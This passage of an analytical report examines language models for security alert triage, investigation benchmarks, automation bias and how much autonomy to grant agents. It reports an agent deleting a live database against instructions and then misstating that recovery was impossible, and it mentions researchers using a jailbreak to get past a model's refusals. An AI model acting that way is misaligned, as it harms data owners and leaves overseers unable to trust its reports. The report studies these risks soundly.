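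These instructions also suit ALERT-BENCH unusually well. The researchers refined them on 170 other alerts from the same four days, and nearly all the attack alerts are alike. Two detection rules, 31101 and 31151, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Both rules respond to rejected requests on a web server, and neither produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else would catch 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms.

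Nobody could have written that filter without seeing the answers, and rejected web requests are often harmless elsewhere. Still, ALERT-BENCH mostly measures whether a model escalates a web scan. By the published counts, three of the five remaining attack alerts were for scans of network services and two were for signs of an intruder gaining administrator privileges. AIDA caught only one of those five. However, three of its seven misses overall had log lines that matched harmless ones except for the time and a process number.

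Whether a SOC should escalate every scan is also debatable. Yang and colleagues count a failed intrusion as an attack attempt, not a true attack, and attempts made up a large share of the supercomputing centre's alerts. An analyst there could rightly ignore most of them. In ALERT-BENCH, though, the scans belonged to a larger campaign, so escalating them early could have been valuable.

A second test supports AIDA more strongly. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with unchanged instructions on another recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms among 317 harmless ones. The one it missed was about a web address that appeared only once in a much larger scan. The Strategist searched for that exact address, found only the original alert, and did not retrieve the rest of the scan.

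Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. On the 300-alert test, the small Qwen3.5 9B model did as well in AIDA as GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, missed 39% of the attack alerts. Gemma 4 31B missed none, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues did not test the leading models of late 2026, so the miss rates of 40% to 70% are weak evidence of how those models would do with an ordinary prompt.

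### The same errors at a realistic base rate

In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts come from an attack, which is far more than a real SOC would see. Suppose instead that 10 in 10,000 do. This is still ten times the share that Yang and colleagues found. If AIDA's error rates stay the same, then

attacks caught = 10 × 0.969 ≈ 9.7

false alarms = 9,990 × 12/1,022 ≈ 117

precision = 9.7 / (9.7 + 117) ≈ 7.6%

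Precision on the benchmark was 94.8%, so the lower base rate alone accounts for the drop. The figure of 117 is uncertain because it comes from only 12 mistakes, and the data are consistent with anything from about 70 to 200.

A precision of 7.6% may be acceptable, since the analysts would read about 127 alerts instead of 10,000. Whether AIDA would be better than Direct-Prompt depends on the cost of a missed attack. At this base rate, Direct-Prompt would catch about 6 of the 10 attacks with about 10 false alarms. AIDA would catch nearly four more, at the price of about 107 more false alarms, or roughly 29 for each additional attack. This is a good bargain if the attack is a theft of customer data, but not if it is a scan that failed. (The comparison is rough, because Direct-Prompt's false alarm rate comes from a single mistake.)

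The supercomputing centre's network monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a nine-person SOC. At AIDA's error rate, this volume would produce roughly 280 to 1,600 false alarms a day, and the model would cost $2,600 to $14,600 a day. A centre like this would need cheaper filters to remove most of the alerts before they reach the model.

### Limiting what a model may close

Another way to protect against wrongful dismissals is to decide in advance which alerts the model may close. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems. Ordinary programs combined weak signals about a person or machine into alerts. A language model then decided which alerts should reach an analyst.

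Canale counts whole attacks as well as alerts, because an attack can set off several alerts and is hidden from analysts only if the model closes all of them. In a two-day run, the programs detected 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. A language model that judged every alert removed about 90% of the false alarms. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite did so for 17 (44%). Flash-lite did even worse without the tables that link people to their accounts and devices, which is further evidence that local context matters.

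Canale recovered 6 of the 17 erased attacks by letting flash-lite close an alert only when it was at least 90% confident and the programs' risk score was below 0.9. Canale then built a system with better detection programs and a fixed policy that acts before the model. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst, as do certain rare and severe signals. The model may close the others only if it is at least 90% confident.

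Canale ran this system on three simulated versions of the company, each with different random events. The programs detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of what Gemini 4 decided. The other 25 depended on the model, which dismissed none of them and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. On three new worlds, it left no alert open for 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. The policy limits the damage from the model's mistakes but doesn't improve its judgement. Attackers can influence some of the text in logs, which can mislead the model, but the policy still prevents it from closing the riskiest alerts.

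Much of the improvement also came from better detection before the model was involved. In one world, the share of attacks that Gemini 4 passed on to the analysts rose from 37% to 67% when it received alerts from the better programs, with the same number of false alarms. The programs initially missed thefts of large amounts of data that were visible in only one log. Comparing the volume with an overall average raised false alarms over nightly backups. Canale then compared each account's activity with what was normal for that account, that data and that hour, which caught 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false alarms. For an alert about the 3 a.m. backup, a record of normal activity at that hour may help more than a better model.

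The simulation is a favourable setting because its logs are complete and attacks are far more common than at a real company of that size. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the programs had only one kind of log and detected hired test attackers' activity only once while limited to 100 false alarms a day.

### Attacks of a new kind

Canale wrote ten of the simulation's 26 attack types after tuning the detection rules on the other sixteen. The full system found 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but 14 of 81 attacks of the new types (17%). These counts add up to the totals for the first three worlds (209 attacks and 127 detections), where Gemini 4 erased no detections. The low rate on new types therefore came from the programs that run before the model, which missed most of the new attacks and so never passed them to it.

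Training a model for triage can also make it worse at judging new attacks. Canale trained a small model by rewarding it for its verdicts. It gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the average rewards are

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

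sending to an analyst: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns a higher expected reward than escalating it when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4, where p is the probability that the alert is an attack. A model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Under this scheme, a missed attack is only one and a half times as bad as a needless review, which few SOCs would accept.

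Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from attack types it had never seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the training run. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but can't confirm it. A much larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. A second round of training on labelled examples, without rewards, reduced the figure to 13%.

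Specialised classifiers can also be confidently wrong about new kinds of attack. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied systems in which a fast model reads every request to a website and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more careful reviewer. They trained the classifier ModernBERT on several families of attack but left one out. When the missing family was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to make a server hand over files from outside its public folders, ModernBERT rated 37% to 60% of the path traversal requests as less than 5% likely to be attacks. It caught nearly all of the same requests when its training included that family. A SOC that sent only low-confidence verdicts to people would never have them review the attacks that the classifier confidently rated as harmless.

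Two general-purpose commercial models, Jev and Clef, did much better, even though neither was trained on the site's own traffic. When allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests, they caught at least 97.6% of every attack family. When the limit was 0.1%, Jev caught 82% to 97% and Clef 68% to 91%. But their makers don't disclose the training data, so the models may have already seen attacks from these well-known families.

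A fairer test uses attacks published after a model's release. Jev escalated all nine such attacks, and Clef escalated four of five. Kisielewicz and colleagues also made harmless requests by replacing the malicious part of an attack with ordinary values, and Jev escalated 37% of them. Jev therefore reacts partly to the form of a request. This helps it with new attacks that resemble old ones, but causes false alarms when legitimate software sends something unusual.

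## From security benchmarks to live operations

Language models performed very differently in two 2026 tests of SOC work. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for investigating intrusions in one test, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 3.8% of an intruder's actions in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from how much of the investigation each test leaves to the model. Neither score reflects the effect of the analyst who, in a working SOC, reads the model's report and may correct it or simply accept it.

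### What the model has to find for itself

Meta's CyberSOCEval and Microsoft's *ExCyTIn-Bench* date from 2025. SIABENCH, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, appeared in March 2026. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) followed in April and, unlike the earlier benchmarks, gives the model no question to answer.

| | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
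|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | A log of what a malicious program did, or a report on attackers | The right options in a multiple-choice question |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question and a database of logs | An answer, after querying the database |
| SIABENCH | The files from one incident and a series of questions | An answer to each question |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | A database of logs | The time of every malicious event |

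In CyberSOCEval, a question can have several right options, and an answer counts only if the model picks exactly the right set. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports that models scored between the teens and the high 20s, in percent, on malware and about 43% to 53% on threat reports. Guessing would score below 2% on either. The malware scores understate how well the models judged individual options, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

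ExCyTIn-Bench has 7,542 questions about eight attacks on a fictional company, whose logs fill 57 tables. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer can earn partial credit for correct steps. Even so, according to SentinelLABS, the average reward was 0.249 and the best model reached 0.368.

SIABENCH is closer to an ordinary investigation. Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal and Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, prepared 229 questions about 25 incidents from websites that train junior analysts. The agent uses command-line tools to examine network traffic, computer memory and suspicious files.

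Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 11 models, answering an average of 81.7% of each incident's questions correctly, followed by GPT-5 with 80.7%. But Sonnet answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in only 5. An early failure could cause later ones, since a model that can't extract a malicious PDF from network traffic can't examine it either. These two models rarely gave up, so most of their failures were wrong answers, which a SOC would find harder to notice than missing ones.

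SIABENCH also has 135 alerts to sort into attacks and false alarms, but only four of the models were tested on this task. GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly in a set where half were real attacks. The other set had 35 alerts, including five attacks. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each missed one of the five, which are too few to estimate a miss rate.

A benchmark question can also give away part of its answer, whereas in a live SOC nobody knows in advance which question to ask. One of the original training questions asked for the address of the PHP file (a kind of web page) that the attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the computer's memory for "php" and found it. The SIABENCH researchers reworded the question to ask whether there was any sign that the attacker had visited a file. The model then searched for programs and compressed archives, and found nothing. In another case the vaguer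 wording helped. When GPT-4o mini was asked which machine was responsible for a port scan, it looked at the volume of traffic and named the wrong one. When it was first asked whether a scan had taken place, it checked which ports each machine had contacted and got the answer right.

### Hunting without an alert

Threat hunting means searching for an intruder when no alert has pointed to one. Chona and colleagues built 26 simulated attack campaigns from recordings of real attack procedures, shifting the times and disguising the names. Each campaign is a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The model queries the database and submits the exact time of each event it considers malicious.

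Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Opus reached that level for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached it for none.

TechIntelPro's *Simbian benchmark finds frontier LLMs fail at cyber defense* reports a much higher figure for the same model, which found an average of 46% of the evidence for each tactic in a comparison of 11 models. The figures may come from different runs, but they are compatible. If one tactic produces 990 events and another produces 10, a model that finds 20 of the 990 and 9 of the 10 averages 46% per tactic but finds only 2.9% of all events. The average per tactic is closer to what a SOC needs, because a few events from each stage can be enough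 to reveal an intruder. But Opus 4.6 effectively missed some tactics altogether.

The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a format that many security tools can use. A SOC that ran the same rules would presumably find most of the events in the key without a language model. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can find what ordinary detection would catch, and provides little evidence of how well it would find attacks that the rules miss.

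Kumar is the founder and chief executive of Simbian, which published the benchmark and sells AI agents for SOCs. Simbian argues that models need a sophisticated harness and, according to TechIntelPro, claims 95% accuracy in customers' systems using such techniques. The company thus benefits if models fail on their own. Its accuracy figure can't be compared with the 3.8%, which measures recall, because a system can be highly accurate and still miss every attack. The same caution applies to the accuracy figures that vendors such as CrowdStrike and Elastic give for their own products. A buyer needs to know how many real attacks the sample contained and who decided the correct verdicts.

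### The same questions without the logs

The 93.9% score comes from *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026). They used Boss of the SOC, a public training exercise from 2017 with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. For 23 of the questions, the agent also received the answers to earlier ones. Kassianik and colleagues then asked the same questions again without logs, tools or earlier answers.

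| | Points with logs and tools | Points from the question alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Three of these models earned at least half the points without seeing any evidence, probably because the exercise or its solutions were in their training data. Fable 5's 88.4% is therefore a better sign of investigative ability than Opus 4.8's 93.9%, though not a conclusive one, because a model that rarely guesses would also score low without the logs.

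More searching didn't produce better answers. Over 93 attempts, Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls and cost $28.80, or about 31 cents per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 calls, cost $43.50 and scored 73.0%. Doubling its budget raised the score by less than one point. These figures exclude the cost of an analyst reading the answers, which could easily be more than 31 cents per attempt.

The same model can also score differently from one month to the next. Kassianik and colleagues reran the three GPT-5.6 models after their account passed an OpenAI verification check, and all three scored between 12 and 15 points lower on this exercise. They can't say whether the verification caused the drop. Refusals are another source of variation. Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its 93 attempts, and the SIABENCH researchers got GPT-5 to finish their tasks only by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets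 round a model's safeguards. A SOC that won't use jailbreaks might see more refusals than the benchmark results suggest.

Models also err in different directions in different tests. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models the relevant system logs from 51 scenarios, some of them harmless activities such as installing software. Several models were good at recognising data theft, but on the other tasks they often mistook harmless activity for an attack, apparently because they treated an unusual name or a burst of activity as a sign of one. In ALERT-BENCH, where GPT-4.1 had to search for the records itself, it mostly dismissed real attacks. The models and logs also differed between the two tests, so the need to search may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a SOC can't assume that a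 model that raised too many false alarms in a test will do the same on the SOC's own systems. Anand and colleagues also found that the same change to a prompt could improve one model's results and worsen another's, and they warn against using their benchmark to rank models.

### SentinelOne's objection

SentinelLABS argues that none of the four benchmarks it reviewed, including CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench, measures what matters to defenders. In a benchmark question, somebody has already worked out what to ask and, often, gathered the evidence. Analysts spend much of their effort on these two tasks, while alerts queue up and new information arrives. SentinelLABS also points out that wrong answers carry no penalty, and that no benchmark reports how long it takes to detect an attack, contain it or repair the damage.

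SentinelOne sells security products, so it has an interest in persuading customers that scores for general-purpose models aren't enough to decide which product to buy. Its objection about ready-made questions is still sound, as the reworded SIABENCH questions illustrate. Other parts of the review are weaker. The summary states that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models, but according to the main text, CyberSOCEval scores answers with a fixed algorithm and uses a model only to help write the questions.

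The review also concludes that skill in mathematics and coding does little to directly improve models' security work. This conclusion is based on models from 2025 and earlier, and later results count against it. On SIABENCH, GPT-4o answered an average of 57.9% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 80.7%, though neither is a specialist security model. GPT-5 also correctly answered 17 of 20 questions about incidents published after its training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain its whole score.

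The 2026 benchmarks address some of the other complaints. Chona and colleagues don't give the model a question, and Kassianik and colleagues charge for searches on some outside databases. None of the benchmarks measures how quickly a security operations centre stops an attack, which would require putting a model into one.

### Eight tickets and a laboratory

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, presented at a workshop in February 2026) describes an AI assistant built for a university security operations centre (SOC). Researchers from the University of South Florida worked there as entry-level analysts and built the assistant to help with that job. It runs on the SOC's own computers because the data may not leave the network. It looks up logs and the reputation of outside addresses, then drafts a report with a verdict.

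Two researchers handled each of eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant. They alternated which method came first, because findings from the first attempt help with the second. Each figure below is an average of four tickets.

| | First time handling the ticket | Second time |
|---|---:|---:|
| By hand | 15.9 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| With the assistant | 10.0 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

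The assistant cut the time spent on all eight tickets by 36%, slightly less than the 40% that Banstola and colleagues report. The fairest comparison is in the first column, where nobody had seen the ticket before, and the saving there is similar, at 37%. But that compares four tickets with four different ones, and one set may have been easier. The times also don't show how many verdicts were right. The people using the assistant had built it themselves. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge this bias and plan a study with the SOC's own analysts.

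In a study of more than 3,000 queries that SOC analysts put to language models over ten months, the analysts mainly wanted explanations, scripts and summaries, and seldom asked for a decision. A triage score is a poor measure of how useful a model is to people who use it this way.

*Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also examined SOC triage, but with alerts from a laboratory. The researchers attacked their own small network, collected 178 alerts and gave them one at a time to eight models, without any surrounding logs. GPT-4o recognised 98 of the 104 attack alerts but also classified 52 of the 74 harmless ones as attacks. A linear support vector machine, a much older classifier that is cheaper to run, had the best overall balance of precision and recall.

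That comparison favours the older method, because the classifier trained on other alerts from the same small network while the language models received no examples. The result still suggests that a SOC with its own labelled alerts may not need a language model to sort them.

The models did worse at assigning priorities, and Rieger and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate how serious alerts are. Part of this result comes from the answer key, which used the detection software's own priority ratings. The software rated 136 of the 178 alerts as low priority, but only 74 were harmless, so at least 62 of the low-priority alerts came from real attacks. A model that treated one of those as urgent lost marks, though many analysts might have agreed with it.

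### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributes the tendency to how people divide limited attention. If that is right, an analyst with a long queue of alerts is especially at risk.

Researchers can measure automation bias by showing people wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians judged case descriptions using systematically biased AI recommendations. The recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output didn't remove the effect. Language models give written explanations, which may be more persuasive than visual ones or may make errors easier to spot.

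In a second randomised trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without a model that reads images. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or about 10%, adopting the wrong prediction made the pathologist's diagnosis worse. This was only 0.2% of all observations, partly because the model was rarely wrong. The same pathologists might have made many more such mistakes with a less accurate model.

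For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians, nearly all qualified specialists, answered questions about skin disease. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. The advice helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

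In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The physicians had also given their own answer before they saw the model's. An analyst who opens a ticket and finds a finished report has no earlier opinion to defend, so automation bias could be stronger in a SOC.

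Good advice from a model doesn't always improve people's decisions. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 did well at diagnosis on its own, but physicians who could use it did not do significantly better than those with conventional resources. In a later trial, AI assistance improved diagnoses, but physicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. A model's high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well a team using it will perform.

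It is uncertain how far these results apply to security, because Moosmann and colleagues studied SOC analysts without AI advice and Banstola and colleagues didn't plant wrong verdicts. The problem looks worse in a SOC because real alerts are rare. If 10 alerts in 10,000 are real and the model dismisses 3 of those 10, an analyst who accepts every dismissal is right more than 99.9% of the time, so checking would almost never seem worth the trouble.

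### What a summary leaves out

Even an analyst free of automation bias can't correct an error if the model's report leaves out the evidence that would reveal it. Suppose the report calls the 3 a.m. backup routine because an administrator account ran Restic and the company uses Restic, but omits that the storage address is new. The same report would fit both a theft and a harmless backup, so a reviewer who reads only the report, however skilled, has to give both the same verdict.

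This makes a second check weaker than it appears. Suppose a model wrongly dismisses 10 attacks and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they can see. If they could see all 10 errors, they would miss 2 attacks on average. But if the deciding fact is missing from 7 of the 10 reports, they can catch only errors in the other 3, and they miss 7.6 attacks on average. Reading the same reports more carefully could reduce this to 7 at best.

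An experienced reviewer can sometimes notice what an assistant has failed to check. One of Banstola and colleagues' tickets concerned a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a request to a website. The assistant called the request malicious, citing the alert itself and the sender's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the server. The analyst noticed that the assistant hadn't examined the request and told it to look at the actual traffic. The request was for an ordinary picture whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", which had triggered a rule that detects the database function REVERSE. The assistant then changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

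The assistant's published instructions include inspecting such traffic and not relying too much on reputation. Either the researchers added these instructions after the mistake, or the assistant didn't follow them. The analyst caught the error because a whole type of evidence was missing. It would be much harder to notice that a single log line was missing, such as the one with the new storage address, because the report would look complete.

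Reviewers need summaries because the logs are too long to read in full. Summaries also help models. In SIABENCH, GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions about computer memory when it worked from summaries of its tools' output, compared with 65% when it worked from the full output. Reports can also include the original records, as those from Banstola and colleagues' assistant must, so that a reviewer can check the points that matter. The reviewer still has to read the records critically. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could see the sources, but when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

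## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

A reviewer who accepts nearly everything a model recommends adds little protection, but if they reread every log, the model saves them no work. An organisation therefore has to set the system's autonomy level, meaning which actions the model may take without a person's approval. This depends on how good the model is, but also on what happens when it is wrong. For the same reason, a junior analyst who knows how to shut down a file server may still need the duty manager's permission to do it.

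### Able and allowed

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make the same distinction for AI agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. They give each system a capability level, from C1 (a tool that returns a result when somebody calls it) to C5 (a system that could run an entire operation), and a separate allowed level, from A1 to A5.

| | What the agent may do | What people do |
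|---|---|---|
| A1 | A single task when a person calls it | Carry out the work and correct errors directly |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out a series of steps | Supervise, approving actions that they can't reverse or contain |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, even by irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Make and execute decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

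A system's capability limits how much autonomy it can have, so a C3 system can't go above A3. The company then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if it isn't, considers a lower one. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

ExxonMobil gives two of its systems one level less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised (C4), but a bad repair can corrupt downstream data, so a person approves the consequential steps (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only give advice, because there is no independent source to check its conclusions against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down the well.

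Zheng and colleagues say the two cases show that the framework manages risk effectively. But they report no incident counts and no comparison with other ways of deciding, so the cases show only that a company can apply the levels. They also leave the hardest step, judging whether a risk is acceptable, to the company's existing questionnaires.

The word "reversible" also needs some care. Zheng and colleagues describe the repair jobs as reversible but also warn about the corruption. Both can be true, because an engineer can restore the data but can't take back a decision somebody made while the data were wrong.

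### Reading, isolating, shutting down

One system can have a different level of autonomy for each action. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) take this approach in a security operations center (SOC). Their system may read logs freely and may quarantine a mailbox once a second model has checked the reasoning, but an analyst must click a button before it can disconnect a machine or shut down part of the network.

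They group disconnecting a machine with irreversible actions, which is odd, because an administrator can reconnect it. What nobody can reverse is the interruption, and its harm varies a great deal from machine to machine. For the 3 a.m. backup, it makes more sense to sort actions by the harm of a mistake than by the type of command:

| Action | If it is a mistake | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
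| Read the logs | Usually little harm | Act alone |
| Isolate one laptop | One person can't work until somebody reconnects it | Act alone, with a prompt check afterwards |
| Shut down the file server | Everyone who needs its files has to stop | Ask first |

Even letting an agent read everything carries some risk, because it can copy a secret to a place where more people will see it. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined the records of 45 sessions in which a developer worked with coding agents. They found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the sessions, 1,326 records in all. Many were in the agents' own messages, and agents had also passed them into commands.

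Limits on an agent also have to be enforced outside its instructions, for example through its access rights. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but its access rights let it change the live database, and it deleted the contents. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent then said the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and recovered it.

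The agent was thus wrong about whether to act and then about whether anyone could repair the damage. A rule that lets an agent take any reversible action shouldn't rely on the agent's own opinion of what is reversible. The company PocketOS reportedly lost its backups too when its agent deleted a live database in 2026. Read-only access to the live data or a separate account for deletions would have prevented both losses, however badly the agents had reasoned.

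### What approval costs

Requiring approval can prevent mistakes, but it takes time, and reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delays and errors cause. In the earlier case of 10 attacks in 10,000 alerts, a model with the error rates of the triage system AIDA would catch 9.7 of the attacks on average and raise 117 false alarms. It would recommend isolating a machine in each of these cases.

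The losses here are invented. A missed attack counts as a loss of 1,000 and a review as a loss of 1. Waiting for approval adds a loss of 20 for each real attack. Reviewers reject 90% of the false alarms, but also 5% of the attacks.

| | Model acts alone | Model waits for approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks the model misses | 311 | 311 |
| Attacks the reviewers reject | 0 | 484 |
| Damage during the wait | 0 | 184 |
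| Reviewing time | 0 | 127 |
| Needless isolations, at 5 each | 587 | 59 |
| Total | 898 | 1,165 |
| Total if each needless isolation costs 50 | 6,176 | 1,693 |

With c as the cost of a needless isolation, the totals are

- acting alone: 311 + 117c
- waiting for approval: 1,106 + 11.7c

They are equal when c is about 7.5. The same model, with the same error rates, should therefore isolate a laptop on its own if a mistake costs 5 and ask before disconnecting a file server if a mistake costs 50.

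The largest extra cost of approval comes from the reviewers' mistakes. If they never dismissed a real attack, approval would be cheaper than letting the model act alone whenever a needless isolation costs more than about 3. Automation bias might instead lead them to approve everything. The company would then pay 321 more than if the model acted alone, because of the delay and the reviewers' time, without preventing any needless isolations.

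How much autonomy to grant also depends on the number of attacks. With one attack in 10,000 alerts, the break-even cost falls from 7.5 to about 1.8, because reviewers see mostly false alarms. With 100 attacks, it rises to about 66, and the model should disconnect even the file server without waiting. A company could reasonably allow the model more autonomy during a wave of attacks than in a quiet month, provided it had worked this out beforehand.

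The delay is hard to estimate because few people measure it. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that ends with human approval. But the stages they timed, from the first warning to the written recommendation, add up to 6.3 seconds, which leaves no time for human approval. The full cycle could take an hour at 3 a.m.

### How much testing a claim needs

The comparison treats the error rates as known. In practice somebody has to estimate them, and a clean record proves less than most people expect. If a model is wrong with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

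p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

If a model makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by n. The true error rate could be far lower, but the data can't rule out any rate below the bound. To support a claim at this confidence level that a model errs less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs 2,995 trials without an error, or about 4,740 with one.

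Errors on rare cases are much harder to test for than errors on common ones. If 10 in every 10,000 alerts are attacks, a SOC needs about 3,000 alerts to collect 2,995 harmless ones, but about three million to collect 2,995 attacks. At 10,000 alerts a day, that would take about 300 days, and analysts would have to identify every attack independently of the model.

Whether a SOC can justify letting a model isolate machines on its own depends mainly on the model's false alarm rate. In the example where a needless isolation costs 50, letting the model act alone costs less once it raises fewer than about 15 false alarms in 10,000 alerts, provided it still catches as many attacks. About 1,940 harmless alerts in a row without a false alarm would be enough evidence that the rate is that low. AIDA raised 12 false alarms in 1,022 alerts, which is far above the threshold, but a SOC could gather this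 evidence for a better system within days.

Whether a model should be allowed to close alerts that nobody will look at again depends on its miss rate, and evidence about that rate accumulates hundreds of times more slowly. A SOC will therefore usually have much less evidence that a model can be trusted to close alerts, even though this seems like the more modest power because nothing visibly happens.

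These counts are valid only if the trials are independent. If a scanner sets off the same harmless alert every night for a year, those 365 alerts amount to roughly one test of the model. Nearly all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH were alike, so even a perfect score there would be little evidence of how well a model handles other kinds of attack.

### Acne treatment in Utah

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system writes new prescriptions for acne treatment. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan for reducing supervision:

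| | Patients | Physicians' part |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | First 100 | Two of them approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Stage two | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards |
| Stage three | No number given | One reviews a monthly sample of 10%, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a somewhat different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third. Nolla can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

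Even if nothing goes wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. If the system made a seriously harmful mistake with one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 10% in the first stage and 39% in the second. The system would therefore most likely reach the third stage before anyone saw such a mistake.

The agreement target is even looser. With 5 disagreements among 100 patients, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Nolla says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the system could meet the target without improving. Physicians might also agree with a recommendation because it came with a plausible explanation.

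Even so, the pilot isn't reckless, because the system can only choose from a list of treatments that people approved in advance. The list has no pills, and the pilot doesn't cover severe acne. Most mistakes with a cream are mild, and patients tend to notice them. The limits on what the system may prescribe therefore do more for safety than the first 600 patients can. A similar schedule for blood thinners, where one mistake can kill, would be hard to defend.

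Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions, uses larger stages. According to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the upper bounds on the error rate would be 1.2% and 0.3%.

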